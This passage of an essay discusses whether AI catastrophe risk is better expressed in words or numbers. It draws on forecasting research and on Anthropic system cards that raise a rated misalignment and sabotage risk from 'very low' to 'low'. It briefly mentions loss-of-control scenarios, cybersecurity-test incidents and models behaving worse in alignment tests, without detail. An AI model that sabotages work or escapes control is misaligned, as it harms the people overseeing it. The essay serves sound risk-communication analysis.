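| 2% | Almost certainly not | Extremely unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | No term | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Khan's 15% would be "unlikely" in a climate report and "very unlikely" in an intelligence report. Only the climate panel has a term for 0.1%, and it uses the same term for one in a million.

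Defining the words doesn't ensure that readers follow the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report, in which "very likely" meant a chance above 90%. Their largest study, published in 2014, had 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants who read the original sentences, and could consult the panel's table of definitions, took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Those who read versions with the numerical range printed beside each term came closer to the panel's meaning and distinguished better between the terms, though the ranges didn't remove the problem.

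If people read statements about AI in the same way, they will underestimate a risk that experts call "very likely" and overestimate one that experts call "very unlikely". An easy remedy is to print the numerical range each time, but that means using numbers again, though less precise ones.

### What rounding loses

Less precise numbers might be better if the extra precision is false. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this for political events in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 forecasts from the tournaments in which Tetlock's volunteers competed, rounded them into categories like those that intelligence analysts express in words, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even when the researchers excluded extreme probabilities and short-term forecasts.

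Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to some events and 75% to others, and an editor replaces both figures with "likely", which readers take to mean 67.5%. If the forecaster was right about both groups, the replacement worsens the expected Brier score by 0.075², or about 0.006 per forecast. If every event really had a 67.5% chance and the forecaster's variation was noise, it improves the expected score by the same amount. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding made the scores worse, so the forecasters' finer distinctions must have contained information.

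Nobody can repeat this test for AI catastrophe, because it requires outcomes, so the result doesn't show that a forecaster who says 12% instead of 10% knows more than one who says "unlikely". Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so at least some of the detail in such figures is probably noise. But the gap between 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration lasted through eight weeks of argument, and the two groups also expected different things to happen by 2030. A useful scale for AI risk should distinguish those two estimates, even if it can't distinguish 10% from 12%.

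The usual verbal scales are badly designed for small probabilities. They have several terms for probabilities between 20% and 80%, but one or none for everything below 1%. If an event has a 0.01% chance and readers take its label to mean 3%, they may make the wrong decision. In the earlier worked decision, the precaution was worth taking only if the risk was above 1%, so this misreading would lead the government to take it when it wasn't worthwhile. The Brier score would hardly reflect the mistake, because the expected score would get worse by only about 0.0009. If forecasters can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 3%, giving both the same name would discard information that could change the decision.

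### From "very low" to "low"

AI companies already use verbal ratings. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) rated the risk from misalignment "very low". The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) rated that risk "low rather than very low".

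The summaries of the two cards give no probability range or time period for these ratings, and neither does the fuller assessment of Opus 5. Anthropic also described the event differently each time. For Opus 5, it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" to which its models' misaligned actions substantially contribute. For the September models, it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm". Taken literally, catastrophic harm is worse and should be less likely, yet it got the higher rating. The increase may therefore be larger than it looks, or Anthropic may have meant the same event both times.

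A reader can infer that Anthropic thinks the risk has gone up, but not by how much. The change could be from 0.001% to 0.01%, or from 1% to 5%. An unchanged rating also doesn't mean that the risk stayed the same. In February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. For Opus 5, the risk was very low but higher than for any model before Claude Mythos Preview. The main rating didn't change between February and July, and only the added comparisons showed that Anthropic considered the risk higher than before.

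Anthropic attributes the September change to "increased uncertainty" after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. In alignment tests, the new model behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The new rating therefore seems to reflect reduced trust in the assessment more than worse behaviour.

Trusting an assessment less can raise the estimated risk, as the formula for model error shows. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the assessment is sound and 1% if it isn't. If the chance that it isn't sound rises from 5% to 20%, the total risk rises from about 0.06% to 0.21%. But "low" might instead mean that Anthropic's best guess is unchanged, but it can no longer rule out higher values. A reader can't tell which the company means.

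The ratings need not contradict the "more than 10%" from Anthropic's Hubinger, though readers may also struggle to reconcile the two. The ratings are for existing models, and his figure is for much more capable ones. Readers can see that the claims are compatible only because he stated a period and an outcome.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads with the backing of about 30 governments, describes the disagreement among experts instead of rating the risk. The 2025 edition says that some experts think a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some think it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition says that current systems lack the abilities that a loss of control would require but are improving in relevant ways. This is more informative than an unexplained "low", because readers learn why the risk might grow, but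 they still can't tell whether "implausible" means 1% or one in a million.

### What numbers make possible

People can update numerical probabilities using Bayes' rule. Suppose two officials both call the risk "low", but one means 0.1% and the other means 5%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the first should say about 1% and the second about 34%. If they had used only the word, neither they nor their colleagues could tell whether the two officials should agree about what to do next.

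Numbers also make small changes visible. On Metaculus, forecasters' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. In late January, President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility", a phrase that would have fitted all three figures. The Metaculus forecasters could also be scored within weeks. People who forecast AI catastrophe can't be, so numbers lose part of their advantage there. Giving a number can still commit a forecaster to something, because if they say 0.1% in 2026 and 20% in 2028, other people can ask what changed.

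People can also put a precise number on the wrong question. Harford describes planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They gave much less thought to whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so they would not have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect. He asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates helps people start the serious conversations about AI or avoid them.

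A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. An estimate of the chance of impact that assumed they would succeed might be close to 0%, but someone would still need to build the means of deflecting it. A probability used to decide on a precaution therefore has to leave out the effect of that precaution. The commenter thought this impossible for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product, so there is no clear case without any safety work. The commenter concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are "entirely useless". That goes too far, because a forecaster can give a probability for each of two policies, and a government choosing between them needs only the difference. But most published estimates of p(doom) don't specify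 any policy.

### Ngo's proposal

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) offers a way to discuss the danger without first settling how uncertain everyone should be. Some people, he writes, report the probability that follows from their own model of the world. Others first adjust it for possible flaws and gaps in the model, which he calls Knightian uncertainty. In a conversation he imagines, one person puts the risk from AI at 90%, and the other replies that nobody can forecast the future that well. Both get frustrated without having discussed AI. Ngo says his own debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong like this.

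He also describes how the second habit can distort a number. Suppose someone is 30% confident that there will be a catastrophe and 10% confident that there won't, and assigns the remaining 60% to what they don't understand, much as in Lohn's triplets. According to Ngo, people often add that 60% to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. This person will report a 30% chance of catastrophe if they think the burden is on those who predict it, and 90% if they think it is on those who say AI is safe. Two people with the same view of AI could therefore seem to disagree sharply.

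Ngo advises people to talk about their models where they can. Instead of giving 90%, the first speaker could say, "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive." Listeners might think this justifies 10%, 50% or 90%, but any of them can ask which paths the speaker has considered and why they fail. Speakers who do give a number should say how much they have allowed for Knightian uncertainty. Ngo thinks the main drawback is a small loss of rhetorical force.

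This is good advice for starting a conversation, though one of his examples doesn't follow it. He recommends "we're probably all going to die" over "we're all going to die" because it stays accurate across more levels of Knightian uncertainty. But "probably" means more than 50%, and he has just accepted that a reasonable listener might say 10%.

A commenter objected that people's real disagreement is sometimes about the allowance. The commenter read Cowen's case for going ahead with AI as mainly a view about how to act under deep uncertainty, which describing paths to survival more carefully wouldn't answer. Ngo replied that such philosophical disagreements exist but may not matter much once people discuss the details. That is plausible when the allowance lowers an estimate from 90% to 50%, since most precautions would be worthwhile at either figure, but less plausible when it determines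 whether the risk is high enough to justify a precaution.

Other commenters pointed out that allowing for the chance of being wrong need not be reassuring. One commenter expects many of their own predictions about AI to be wrong and is more pessimistic as a result, because it seems hard to make a system safe without being able to predict when it will acquire dangerous abilities. Another suggested that speakers name the conditions under which their models would fail, such as AI systems proving much worse than expected at improving themselves. Listeners could then look for signs of those conditions, which they can't do if they are told only "90%" or "very high".

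### Choosing a form

Words are enough to put a danger on the agenda, as the Statement on AI Risk did, and they are better than numbers for explaining how a catastrophe might happen. As Lohn argued, a bare figure also leaves out how much evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work by Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. The tests in that work include whether the evidence is sound and whether reasonable people's estimates fall within a narrow range, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on both. A forecaster can say in one sentence how sound the evidence is and how widely estimates vary.

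Numbers are better than words for finding out whether people disagree, for recording how a view changes, and for any decision that depends on whether the risk is above some level. They need a definition of the outcome, a date and an assumption about policy, and an honest range will usually be wide. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is strongest against figures that lack these, such as a survey average that politicians repeat without the question it answered. But replacing such a figure with a word would remove the apparent precision without supplying the definition, date or assumption.

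An official rating that a company or government repeats should probably use both words and numbers. Anthropic could, for example, define "low" as a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that its current models contribute substantially to a catastrophe within a year, and print that range wherever it uses the word. The range might be wrong, but outsiders could ask for the evidence behind each end of it. They would also know how large a change Anthropic was reporting when it raised its rating from "very low" to "low".
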